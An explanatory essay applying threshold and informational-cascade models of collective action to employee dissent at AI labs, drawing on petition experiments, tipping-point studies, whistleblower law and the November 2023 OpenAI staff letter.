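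Political scientists who turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation also found that visibility mattered. With some refinements, the simulation reproduced the theory's prediction that cascades are rare but sweep through most of the population when they occur. The chance of a cascade depended strongly on how much people knew about everyone else's behaviour. The most important people were the early followers, who are willing to join soon after somebody else has started. How widely they could see what others were doing made considerably more difference than the influence of those who went first. This suggests that, for an organiser at a lab, finding a braver first signer matters less than whether the next 20 people hear that someone has signed.

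### Following others because they may know something

The people described so far know what they think and are deciding whether to admit it. In an informational cascade, people are unsure what to think and treat other people's actions as evidence. Rasmusen gives the example of a group in a Korean restaurant that lets one person choose the dishes. The others defer because they trust that person's judgement of Korean food more than their own, not because they are afraid.

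Suppose several researchers are deciding in turn whether to sign a letter protesting that their company is hiding a serious danger. They start out thinking it equally likely that it is or isn't, and each finds a private clue that has a two-thirds chance of being right. The first two sign. The third has found a reassuring clue, but the two signatures suggest two alarming clues, which outweigh it. The third therefore signs too, and so does everyone after that, whatever their own clues suggest. Even if there is no danger, there is a one in nine chance that the first two both found misleading clues and started the cascade. A cascade towards silence can start just as easily. If the first two read their clues as reassuring and decline to sign, people with good reason to worry will keep their evidence to themselves.

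A cascade of this kind is fragile, because everyone can see that the later signatures add little evidence. One well-documented revelation might reverse it. Pressure from management would be harder to dispel, because more proof of a danger staff already know about doesn't make it any safer for them to speak.

*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) applies the idea to the Leipzig protests that helped bring down the East German government. The police and army had crushed a revolt by 500,000 people in 1953, and East Germany had no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. Then people in Leipzig marched on 13 consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell. The study covers 42 Monday demonstrations in five waves, up to 1991.

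On this account, the marches made public how bad the government was, which many people had known only from their own experience. A march's effect depends on how its turnout compares with what people expected. A modest march full of ordinary citizens can change more minds than a huge one that everyone saw coming. People discount a crowd of known radicals, who would have marched anyway. Similarly, a letter from an AI lab's most persistent critics should affect colleagues less than one from researchers who had never complained before.

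Lohmann uses "informational cascade" more loosely than it is used in the example of the researchers, where people stop revealing what they know. Lohmann applies it to the Leipzig protests, where each larger crowd revealed more. This account is quite close to Kuran's, and Slee describes how the two can work together, with early protesters showing others how widespread the discontent is and how the state treats people.

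The later marches give some support to the informational account. By 1990 marching had become much safer, so if fear had been the only thing keeping people at home, turnout should have stayed high. Instead the demonstrations gradually died out. Lohmann attributes this to the marches having little left to reveal, but people also stop marching when they have got most of what they wanted.

None of this explains why anyone would march to change the outcome when one more person in a crowd of 300,000 makes no difference. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two co-authors, drawing on a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, argued that people overestimate their own influence. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, objects that the interviews took place in late 1990. By then everyone knew the protests had succeeded, so respondents could easily have misremembered how powerful they had felt.

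Lohmann shows that people with an accurate sense of their influence can still take part. In a small model, ten people each gain 1 if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of joining that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is worth joining if the cost is below the chance of being decisive, which is the chance that exactly two of the other nine join. If everyone joins whenever their cost is below c, then c has to satisfy

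36c²(1 − c)⁷ = c.

This has three solutions: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. In the first, nobody joins because nobody expects anyone else to. In the second, each person has a 3.6% chance of joining, and the revolt has less than a 1% chance of success. In the third, each has a 28% chance of joining, and the revolt succeeds more than half the time. The people and what they stand to lose and gain are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations of one another differ. A small team at a lab could be stuck at the first solution even if its members don't fear punishment much.

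### What staff at an AI lab stand to lose

The largest part of the penalty C at an AI lab often involves the employee's shares. Employees who leave forfeit their unvested shares. At a private company, they can usually sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale, so the company can have power over them through wealth they have already earned.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently resigned, refused to sign and expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents.

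Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless the company had made the same promise in return. In June it said current and former employees could take part in share sales on equal terms, which removed another way to punish critics.

The agreements could silence people even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares. They also distorted what current staff could learn from those who had left. Former employees are normally the best source of honest criticism, because they no longer depend on their managers. If dozens leave and none complains, an employee with doubts may reasonably conclude that the doubts are unfounded. That conclusion does not follow if those who left had signed a promise to say nothing, but the agreements were secret, so current staff could not easily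 know this.

Dismissal is a more obvious risk, and both Google and OpenAI have dismissed people who had spoken out. It harms some employees much more than others who share the same doubts. Unlike US citizens, foreign workers on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Researchers who speak out also risk losing access to their work. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a safety researcher who leaves may no longer be able to do the research they thought worth doing. Management can impose much of this loss without firing anyone, by moving the researcher to another project or leaving them out of meetings.

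Loyalty to the mission can also keep staff quiet, even when they face no punishment for speaking. Many employees believe that the world is safer if their company stays ahead of less careful rivals, so they think a revolt that damages the company would do harm even if nobody suffered for signing. In the formula, loyalty lowers v, the value of speaking out. If v reaches zero, an employee won't sign even with full protection from punishment. Staff at several competing companies seem to believe this about their own employer, so at least some of them must be wrong.

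An employer that controls someone's income, shares, immigration status and research has several ways to punish dissent. Rubin (2014) argues in *Centralized Institutions and Cascades* that authorities with more than one kind of sanction are better at suppressing dissent after small shocks but more prone to massive cascades after large ones. The theory is about political and economic regimes, and an AI lab is far weaker than a state because its staff can leave. Still, it gives a reason not to treat a long quiet period at such a company as evidence that the next crisis will be small.

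### What makes speaking safer

An outside job offer to the whole staff, such as Microsoft's to OpenAI employees in November 2023, lowers everyone's threshold for speaking out at the same time. If only one researcher gets an offer, only that person's threshold falls, and they may just leave quietly.

Employees who have already sold shares can also better afford to lose their jobs. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth. But the high sale price also raised the value of the shares they kept, so an employee could have become much richer and still had more to lose. How wealth affects employees' willingness to speak probably depends on how much of it they hold in cash rather than unsold shares.

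Senior colleagues who go first can help because they are harder to punish, they may know things that junior staff don't, and their signatures suggest that others will follow. Kuran thinks that a revolutionary leader's first job is to make the existing order look less inevitable by convincing people that others secretly oppose it too. Khomeini told his followers that the Shah's soldiers were their brothers and would join them, and urged them not to fight back even if the soldiers fired. He didn't know exactly what the soldiers thought, but he sensed that many had doubts and tried to convince everyone else of it.

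The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. For example, an employer may not dismiss two engineers for circulating a letter about unsafe working hours. But the law doesn't protect supervisors, who include many of the senior people whose signatures would count most. A letter about military contracts or the speed of AI development may also be unprotected unless the signers can connect it to their own working conditions. Employees can lose protection by disclosing confidential information or disloyally attacking the company's products. Even an employee who wins usually gets back pay and an offer of the old job, perhaps years later, so the law does less to reduce the immediate loss of income than the eventual loss.

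Whistleblower laws protect reports of certain dangers or legal breaches, rather than expressions of doubt in general. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable models. It bars them from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

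These laws make it safer to report a danger alone, without waiting for colleagues to join. They offer much less protection to an engineer who wants to sign an open letter. California's act doesn't protect statements to the press or cover most engineers.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their promises not to criticise the company, 13 people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it covers illegal acts, and much of what worried them wasn't illegal. The prominent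 AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Eleven of the letter's 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, and the OpenAI signers who gave their names had all left. The letter did not lead to a revolt at either company.

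The threshold formula predicts roughly this pattern. People who had left no longer had a job at OpenAI to lose, and the company had just said that their shares were safe, so C had fallen sharply for them. For current employees C was still high, and four anonymous signatures at a company that had employed 770 people half a year earlier couldn't reassure anyone who was waiting for a certain share of the staff to sign first. The Right to Warn letter also lacked two things the November letter had, the backing of the dismissed chief executive and a job offer for everyone who signed.

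But the letter is weak evidence that many other employees secretly agreed. The organisers may have wanted a short list of credible people and never tried to recruit hundreds. Most of the former employees whom OpenAI had just released from their promises didn't sign either, and some of them presumably had nothing critical to say.

### When silence means what it seems to mean

Staff may also be silent because they have no doubts to hide. An OpenAI employee argued this in an online discussion about why people at AI companies don't act on the dangers their leaders describe. The employee wrote that for most people a job is just a job, and few have firm beliefs about where their work is leading. They care about their families, their pay and whether they like their colleagues. The employee compared them to the average Amazon worker, who doesn't have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones,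 and said no taboo is needed to explain why staff at an AI company don't settle deep disagreements over lunch. The employee added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and that a company growing so fast can't get everyone to share one set of beliefs.

The employee knew of only one person OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on fears of an AI catastrophe, and thought that case was complicated. Most people with such fears who left had felt sidelined or unhappy, and many others never applied. On this view, the company has few secret dissenters because people with these fears either never joined or left.

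Others in the discussion replied that this is hardly reassuring, because a company can end up with a contented staff by making everyone with doubts feel unwelcome, even if no manager intends it. One participant also warned against taking suspicion too far. If people treat every failure to find suppressed dissent as proof that the suppression is subtler than expected, no evidence could count against their suspicion. The warning also applies to Kuran's theory, which explains well how a silent workforce could be full of objectors but gives no reason to assume that any particular workforce is.

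If staff are hiding doubts, some should speak up when doing so becomes less risky, and people should be more critical when answering anonymously than under their own names. If staff have no doubts, neither lower risk nor anonymity should make much difference. Comparing current and former employees is less informative, because those who left can speak more freely and are also more likely to have had doubts to begin with.

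Both can also be partly true of the same company. If people with the strongest doubts tend to leave, those who remain may still object, but the company has lost the ones most likely to sign first. In the company of 1,000 objectors, where v runs from almost 0 to 90, a revolt starts if the penalty is no higher than 90. Suppose the 112 strongest objectors resign one by one over a few years. The other 888 object as much as before, but none of them will sign until the penalty falls below 80.

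## What experiments and petition records show about joining because others have

Granovetter and Kuran both assume that people consider how many others have joined. Watching real protests is a poor way to check this, because employees who sign a letter one after another may be following their colleagues or all reacting to the same email.

### Why a steep curve does not prove influence

Suppose a lab announces a plan, and 700 of its 1,000 employees would sign a letter against it even if nobody else did. They hear about the letter at different times, and each signs as soon as they hear. The letter has 20 signatures after one hour, 120 after two, 420 after three, 620 after four and 700 after five. A graph of these totals looks just like a cascade, even though no one signed because others had.

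The fact that people signed together is weak evidence that they influenced one another. Members of one team may all sign within ten minutes, but they also work on the same project, report to the same manager and chose the same kind of job. Similar people tend to react alike to the same news.

Online petitions leave detailed records of how signatures accumulate, but these records have the same weakness. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) tracked 8,326 petitions to the British government every day for two years. The government promised a reply to any petition with 500 signatures. Only 534 petitions reached that number, 230 of them on the day they opened and only 31 after more than 30 days. Petitions with more signatures on their first day tended to get more in total.

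Early signatures may have attracted later ones, but a petition about something many people care about would do well on its first day and afterwards even if every signer decided alone. Hale and colleagues accept that their data can't show what caused what. They suggest that either people spread successful petitions through their social networks on the first day, or the visible count brought in people with higher thresholds.

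In a follow-up study, *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) checked 19,789 petitions on the government's next petition website every hour. Half never got a second signature, and only 0.1% reached the 100,000 signatures needed for a debate in parliament. Those that reached 100,000 within three months had collected about 3,000 on average in their first ten hours.

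They described this growth with a simple equation. If N(t) is the number of signatures t hours after launch, then

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + μ r(t)),

where μ is the appeal of the particular petition and r(t) is how well the website as a whole is still reaching new people at that point. Each signature brings in μ r(t) more over the next hour. After ten hours r(t) had fallen to 0.1%, and after a day a petition's fate was practically settled.

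Threshold models usually predict that signatures will follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while the few people with low thresholds sign, then rapidly. Yasseri and colleagues found no slow start, even in the most successful petitions. They explain this by the fact that signing had almost no downside. The website displayed only the name of the petition's creator, so many people were willing to sign as soon as they heard about it. Reaching those people was harder, because about half of the visitors came from Facebook or Twitter, where people soon stop seeing a post.

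This is consistent with the threshold model, which includes people with a threshold of zero. But it means a petition can gather many signatures within hours without anyone waiting for others to sign first.

Petition records can also leave out failed petitions. *The Message or the Messenger?*, a 2017 study of how petitions spread, used 3,682 petitions from the White House website. The site listed a petition publicly only if it got 150 signatures within 30 days, so the data contain none that fell short of that threshold. A study of why protests stall at a handful of names would need those petitions.

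### Adding signatures at random

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly choosing which petitions start with more signatures. The two groups of petitions are then equally appealing on average, so any later difference between them must come from the added names.

*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments on Change.org, a website where anyone can post a petition. In 2014 researchers picked 200 recent petitions and added 12 signatures to a random half of them. Over the next two weeks, that half attracted an average of 2.32 further signatures per petition, against 1.74 for the other half. If the added signatures had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about 8% of the time, so the result was inconclusive.

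For the 2016 experiment, the researchers wrote 400 petitions asking US states to reduce economic inequality through taxes. Sixty students and staff at Stony Brook University who supported all of the petitions provided the initial signatures, and each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 of these. The petitions attracted about four outside signatures each, mostly from people who signed many of them, including one who signed 321.

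Without those repeat signers, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47, those with 23 gained 0.51, those with 41 gained 0.62, and those with 59 gained 0.81. The trend was statistically significant but tiny. Van de Rijt and colleagues calculate that about 150 initial signatures produce one extra signature. This effect is far too weak to start a cascade, which needs each signature to bring in about one more.

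However, few people saw the petitions, which limited the number of extra signatures. Going from 5 initial signatures to 59 still increased later signatures by about 70%. Nobody knows whether the proportional increase would be the same for a letter that a whole company reads.

The experiment also tested only one way in which numbers could matter, by showing readers that more strangers had signed. None of the petitions had enough signatures to earn a more prominent place on the website, and the initial signers had not told their friends. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect that friends' names would have had more effect. They also cite an earlier online laboratory study by Margetts and others, which found that people were more willing to sign a petition when they learned how many others had signed.

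It isn't clear whether the first few signatures matter most. The 2014 project also included other kinds of help, such as funding, and a university press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), reports that doubling the funding did not double the success. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, concluded that "it's the initial boost that matters". But in the 400 petitions, the largest gain came between 41 and 59 signatures, and the smallest between 5 and 23. There were so few outside signers that this pattern could easily be chance.

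*A Field-Experimental Study of Emergent Mobilization in Online Collective Action* (Gonzalez Vaillant, Tyagi and colleagues, 2015), another experiment on Change.org, compared petitions with similar profiles, organising strategies and initial numbers of signatures. The differences in final support were as extreme as theories of tipping points would suggest, but the petitions did not grow in the expected way.

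Showing people what is popular may also redirect support without adding to it. *How digital design shapes political participation* examines what happened when the British petition website began listing trending petitions on its homepage. The number of petitions with over 100,000 signatures rose from 3 to 14, but people did not seem to sign more petitions overall. They signed the popular ones in place of others. This shift should matter less at a lab where only one letter is going round.

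### Groups that tip and groups that stay stuck

Petitions show people joining or staying out. Laboratory experiments can follow a whole group as it abandons one way of behaving for another.

Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). In each round, each random pair saw a picture of a face, and both members typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who kept pushing a different name.

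In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, only 6% of the other members on average were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed to get the new name adopted was 21%. In one pair of groups, one additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

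The researchers' model suggests how a quarter of a group can win over the rest. In it, people choose the name that should pay best given their last 12 or so encounters. If a quarter of the people someone meets use the new name, there is about a 1.4% chance that it will have come up in most of the last 12 encounters. If only 15% use it, the chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else. If the minority is large enough, a second person is likely to switch before the first gives up. Otherwise, the few who switch soon go back to the old name, as happened in the groups where the new name didn't catch on.

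Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Their model gives a higher tipping point when people have longer memories. Earlier theoretical work had put the figure as low as 10%, and observers of women's entry into corporate leadership had put it at 30% or close to 40%. The players in the experiment had no reason to care which name won. At a lab with 1,000 employees, a committed quarter would be 250 people who openly opposed the leadership and refused to back down, which is already a large revolt.

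A group can also stay stuck with something all its members dislike. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested this with 1,020 people in 54 groups, nearly all with 20 members. Participants met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, members started to earn more from green, until everyone preferred it. But two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, and each person's penalty was larger when fewer people had chosen their colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

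Let b be what a person gains by choosing the colour they prefer, and p the largest possible penalty for a mismatch. Once a share of the group equal to

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

has switched, it pays for everyone else to switch too. This is the tipping point. Some people will switch earlier because they think their example will speed up the change. If someone expects to bring it forward by γ rounds, their own threshold is

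0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p.

In the baseline version of the experiment, the tipping point was 43%, which makes b/p equal to 0.14. A person would go first only if they expected their example to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. In another version, where green was worth more and the tipping point was 30%, expecting to bring it forward by one and a half rounds was enough.

The model predicted that groups would switch to green if the tipping point was below about 35% and stay with blue if it was higher. It was right for 96% of the groups. When participants could set the penalty for a mismatch, they set it too high and trapped themselves in the worse norm. The people who started a change tended to be more willing than the others to take risks, and to dislike conformity more.

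Everyone in this experiment knew how and when preferences were changing, so nobody had to guess whether the others secretly wanted green. This is good evidence that a group can stay stuck even without pluralistic ignorance, because going first carries a penalty. Beliefs still mattered, though. Andreoni and colleagues found that helping a group develop a common understanding of the benefits of change made it more likely to switch.

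### Correcting what people believe about each other

Studying hidden opinion requires a different kind of experiment. Researchers measure what people privately think, ask them to guess what others think, and then tell some of them what others actually think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind in Saudi Arabia, where by custom a husband usually has the final word on whether his wife works. The sample was 500 married men, according to *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty.

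The vast majority of the men privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men, even their own neighbours, agreed. The researchers then told some of the men, chosen at random, the true level of support. Those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and four months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

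This is probably the clearest evidence that pluralistic ignorance can hold back action and that learning what others actually think can prompt it. A later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimate among both men and women, but found markedly different patterns on how mothers' work affects the family. People may misjudge each other on one question and not on a closely related one, so a lab's staff could misjudge how many colleagues distrust the chief executive but still know how many would want a new one.

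The Saudi men were also deciding whether to sign up for a job service, not whether to protest. A household can sign up whatever its neighbours do. Learning that others agree may be enough for that kind of decision, but not for one that is dangerous to make alone.

Company directors are a closer comparison. *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) surveyed outside directors of American companies, who sit on the board but are not executives. When a company was performing badly, they tended to underestimate how many of their fellow directors shared their worries about its strategy. This made them less likely to raise those worries in meetings, and the company was more likely to stick with the strategy. A survey can't rule out other causes as firmly as the Saudi experiment can. Still, outside directors meet regularly in a small group and have the formal power to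 replace the chief executive, so if they misread one another, engineers in different buildings probably do too.

### When larger numbers keep people at home

All of this evidence points towards numbers encouraging people, sometimes only slightly. The best experiment on a real street protest found the opposite.

Hong Kong's democracy movement used to march every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to China. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked students at a Hong Kong university, a week before the 2016 march, whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought would, with a bonus for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students that 17% of those in the study planned to go. Two weeks later they asked who had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the study.

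The news meant a larger march than expected for students who had guessed too low, and a smaller one for those who had guessed too high. Only 37 students went, and the published percentages work out as follows.

| Student's earlier guess | Went, if not told the true figure | Went, if told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

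Students became less likely to go when they learned that more of their peers planned to, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that a student's chance of going fell by about half a percentage point for each percentage point increase in the turnout they expected among the other participants.

The numbers are small. Three more marchers among the 113 students in the bottom row would have cut the gap from 6.4 points to 3.7, and the result in the top row falls just short of the usual standard of significance. But in two separate groups, the effect ran opposite to the new information, and the combined result is unlikely to be chance. The obvious biases would also have pushed the result the other way. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took a high turnout as a sign that the cause was good, would have been more likely to march after hearing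 that many others would.

Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations, with some evidence for each. A student who wants the march to reach a certain size may stay at home if enough others are going. Students also thought the authorities were more likely to crack down on a large march. Finally, going to a small march is a stronger sign of a person's convictions. Students who went after learning that turnout would be low had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did, so they may have had more reason to be seen there.

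The second explanation and the idea of safety in numbers can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. The danger to each participant is the chance that the authorities punish anyone, multiplied by the chance that they then pick that participant. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of retaliating against a letter with 50 signatures, and would then fire one signer in five. The risk to each signer is 2%. With 300 signatures, management feels threatened and the chance of retaliation rises to 50%, but the company can fire only one signer in 20. The risk is now 2.5%. If the company were certain to retaliate in both cases, the risk would fall from 20% to 5%. Larger numbers therefore protect people best when punishment is certain, and may not protect them at all when management tolerates small protests but not large ones.

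Petition records weakly support the first explanation, that people leave the work to others. On the earlier British website, signing slowed after a petition reached the 500 signatures that guaranteed a reply. A later version of the site had targets of 10,000 and 100,000, and the pattern of signing changed at those two numbers. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019), which covers 10,950 petitions from 2015 to 2017, suggests that people may think a petition has succeeded once it reaches a target, or that its creator may campaign less hard. A staff letter with a public goal of 500 names could similarly gain signatures more slowly after reaching 500.

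Other people's participation can encourage someone to join at one stage and discourage them at another, which Granovetter's simple model can't handle. Cantoni and colleagues think discouragement is most likely in long-running movements that face a partly tolerant government, where each march is one of many and small ones are fairly safe. They expect high numbers to encourage people in a single confrontation that will either bring down a regime or end in defeat. By this reasoning, high numbers are more likely to discourage staff at a company where petitions circulate every year, as in Hong Kong, and more likely to encourage them during a sudden crisis over who should run the company.

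### How far these people resemble lab employees

Most of these participants gave up a few dollars or a few seconds to join, so the petition results are a weak guide to a letter that could get its signers fired. Someone who risks nothing by signing doesn't need safety in numbers. The signature count had a small effect on Change.org, but it could have a much larger effect on a frightened employee.

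Employees also know each other, so a researcher at a lab may see that their manager and three teammates have signed a letter, while a reader of a petition about taxes sees only that 59 strangers have. Most British petitions failed to reach enough willing signers before people lost interest, but someone at a lab can post a letter where nearly everyone will see it within an hour. A staff letter is therefore more likely to fail because of fear or disagreement than because too few people saw it.

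People are probably less tempted to leave the work to others at a lab with a few hundred staff than in a march of 26,000. Colleagues can notice who hasn't signed, and a threat to resign is stronger the closer it comes to including everyone.

The laboratory groups also had no equivalent of management. Centola's confederates could keep repeating the new name until the others gave in, and nobody could remove them, promise them a promotion or move them to another group.

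## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The experiments involved no managers, and their participants had little to lose. When OpenAI's staff revolted against the board in November 2023, their jobs and shares were at stake, and some of the company's top managers helped lead them. The episode is also unusually well documented, because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company and several of the people involved had to describe it under oath.

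### Five days in November

OpenAI's board was responsible for making sure that the company's AI served humanity, even if that cost investors money. It had no legal duty to investors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He too had a threshold for acting, which was the number of directors who might vote with him. After several directors left, he sent the three independent ones, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

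On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call, minutes before announcing it publicly. To explain the decision, they said little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned within hours. Staff seem to have found out when the public did. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* lists a report of the dismissal at 1pm in California and a report 42 minutes later that the company was preparing an all-staff meeting. Staff asked pointed questions at a hastily called meeting, and three top engineers had resigned by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’*.

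By Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had told staff that Altman's firing was due to a "breakdown in communication", not wrongdoing. Microsoft and Thrive Capital, the two biggest investors, pressed for Altman's return. One investor said everyone was in the office and no one was working. In Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman recalls employees cancelling their Thanksgiving plans and packing into backyards to give speeches about what to do next. Altman's allies spent Saturday morning at his house designing a backup company called Phoenix, according to Farnam Street, which interviewed Brockman. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about merging the two companies, an idea he disliked and which quickly came to nothing.

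Some investors treated Altman's return as almost certain, but late on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The company was also willing to hire any OpenAI employee who followed them.

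Staff sent the board their letter on Monday. At first the directors held firm, and The Irish Times reported that they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. About a day later they agreed in principle to bring Altman back under a new board of D'Angelo and two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

### The letter and its signatures

The letter called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Staff demanded that the whole board resign, appoint two new lead independent directors, and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Signers therefore threatened to leave without fully committing to it.

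Journalists counted the signatures as they came in. Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* relays Wired's count of 490, and the journalist Kara Swisher posted one of 505. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported totals later that day.

| Monday 20 November, New York time | Signatures | Total staff, as reported | Source |
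|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 490 | not given | Slashdot, from Wired |
| Morning | 505 | 700 | Engadget, from Swisher |
| 11:39am | over 500 | about 700 | Shontell |
| 2:33pm | over 700 | about 770 | Engadget, from Bloomberg |
| 6:43pm | over 700 | 770 | Jones |
| End of the day | 747 | 770 | The Irish Times |

The times are when each outlet published or updated its story, so the true counts may have been higher by then. The outlets also disagreed about the size of the company. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, based on a copy of the letter, gives more than 500 signers out of roughly 770 staff. A count of 505 is 72% of 700 people but 66% of 770. The final total is uncertain by a couple of dozen. Brockman put it at about 95%, or roughly 730 people, while Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain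 on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that more than 750 had signed within days.

The first 500 or so people signed the letter in less than nine hours, mostly overnight, if they all signed the final version. That version refers to Microsoft's new team, which Shontell says was announced around 3am in New York, or midnight in California. Some people may have signed an earlier draft. In text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter.

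### What made it easy to sign

Sutskever did not see the revolt coming. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and the author of a 2025 book about OpenAI, reported that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. Under oath, he denied this but said he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". He had co-founded the company and led its research, so his surprise is a good example of Kuran's point that well-placed insiders can badly misjudge how people will react.

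News of Altman's dismissal reached all the staff on the same afternoon, whereas most grievances at work spread slowly and people who share one may not know it. The dismissal was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew about it, knew that their colleagues knew, and so on. Nobody had to take the risk of raising the subject. The board then gave staff new reasons to object, each of which was, in Granovetter's terms, another incident that could have started a riot. At a meeting over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Sutskever recalls Toner replying that this would be consistent with the company's mission. Shear's appointment on Sunday night gave OpenAI its third chief executive in three days.

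Staff had also seen one another take sides before they had to sign anything. When Altman posted on X on Saturday night that he loved the OpenAI team, employees responded with heart emojis. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* calls it "the night of a hundred hearts" and reports that most employees, including Murati, took part. Posting a heart was much less risky than threatening to resign, but a nervous engineer who saw hundreds of them could estimate how many colleagues might sign a letter. This support may not have been entirely spontaneous. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary and so a weak source, describes a crisis adviser urging an aggressive social-media campaign from Altman's house.

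Murati was the first to sign the letter, according to Field, and Sutskever signed too. Signing a staff petition usually means defying the people who decide your pay, your projects and whether you keep your job, but at OpenAI many of those people had already signed. Only the board could punish the signers, and its independent members didn't manage anyone. Sutskever's signature also showed that the board was splitting. On Monday morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the directors were close to resigning, and gave as her reason that Sutskever had "signed our petition".

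The revolt had leaders and outside help. Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft the letter. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". This is second-hand evidence from a director on the losing side, but it is consistent with how quickly events followed. Slee's complaint that threshold models leave out organisers applies strongly here.

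Microsoft's offer made the letter safer to sign and its threat easier to believe. In the letter, staff told the board that Microsoft had promised positions for all of them. Nadella had his own reasons for making the offer, and testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining a rival, according to Courthouse News. The offer was less solid than it looked, but the board only had to believe it for a few days for the threat to work. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report that the offer was only verbal, and that one employee doubted Microsoft would pay for the OpenAI shares staff would lose by moving.

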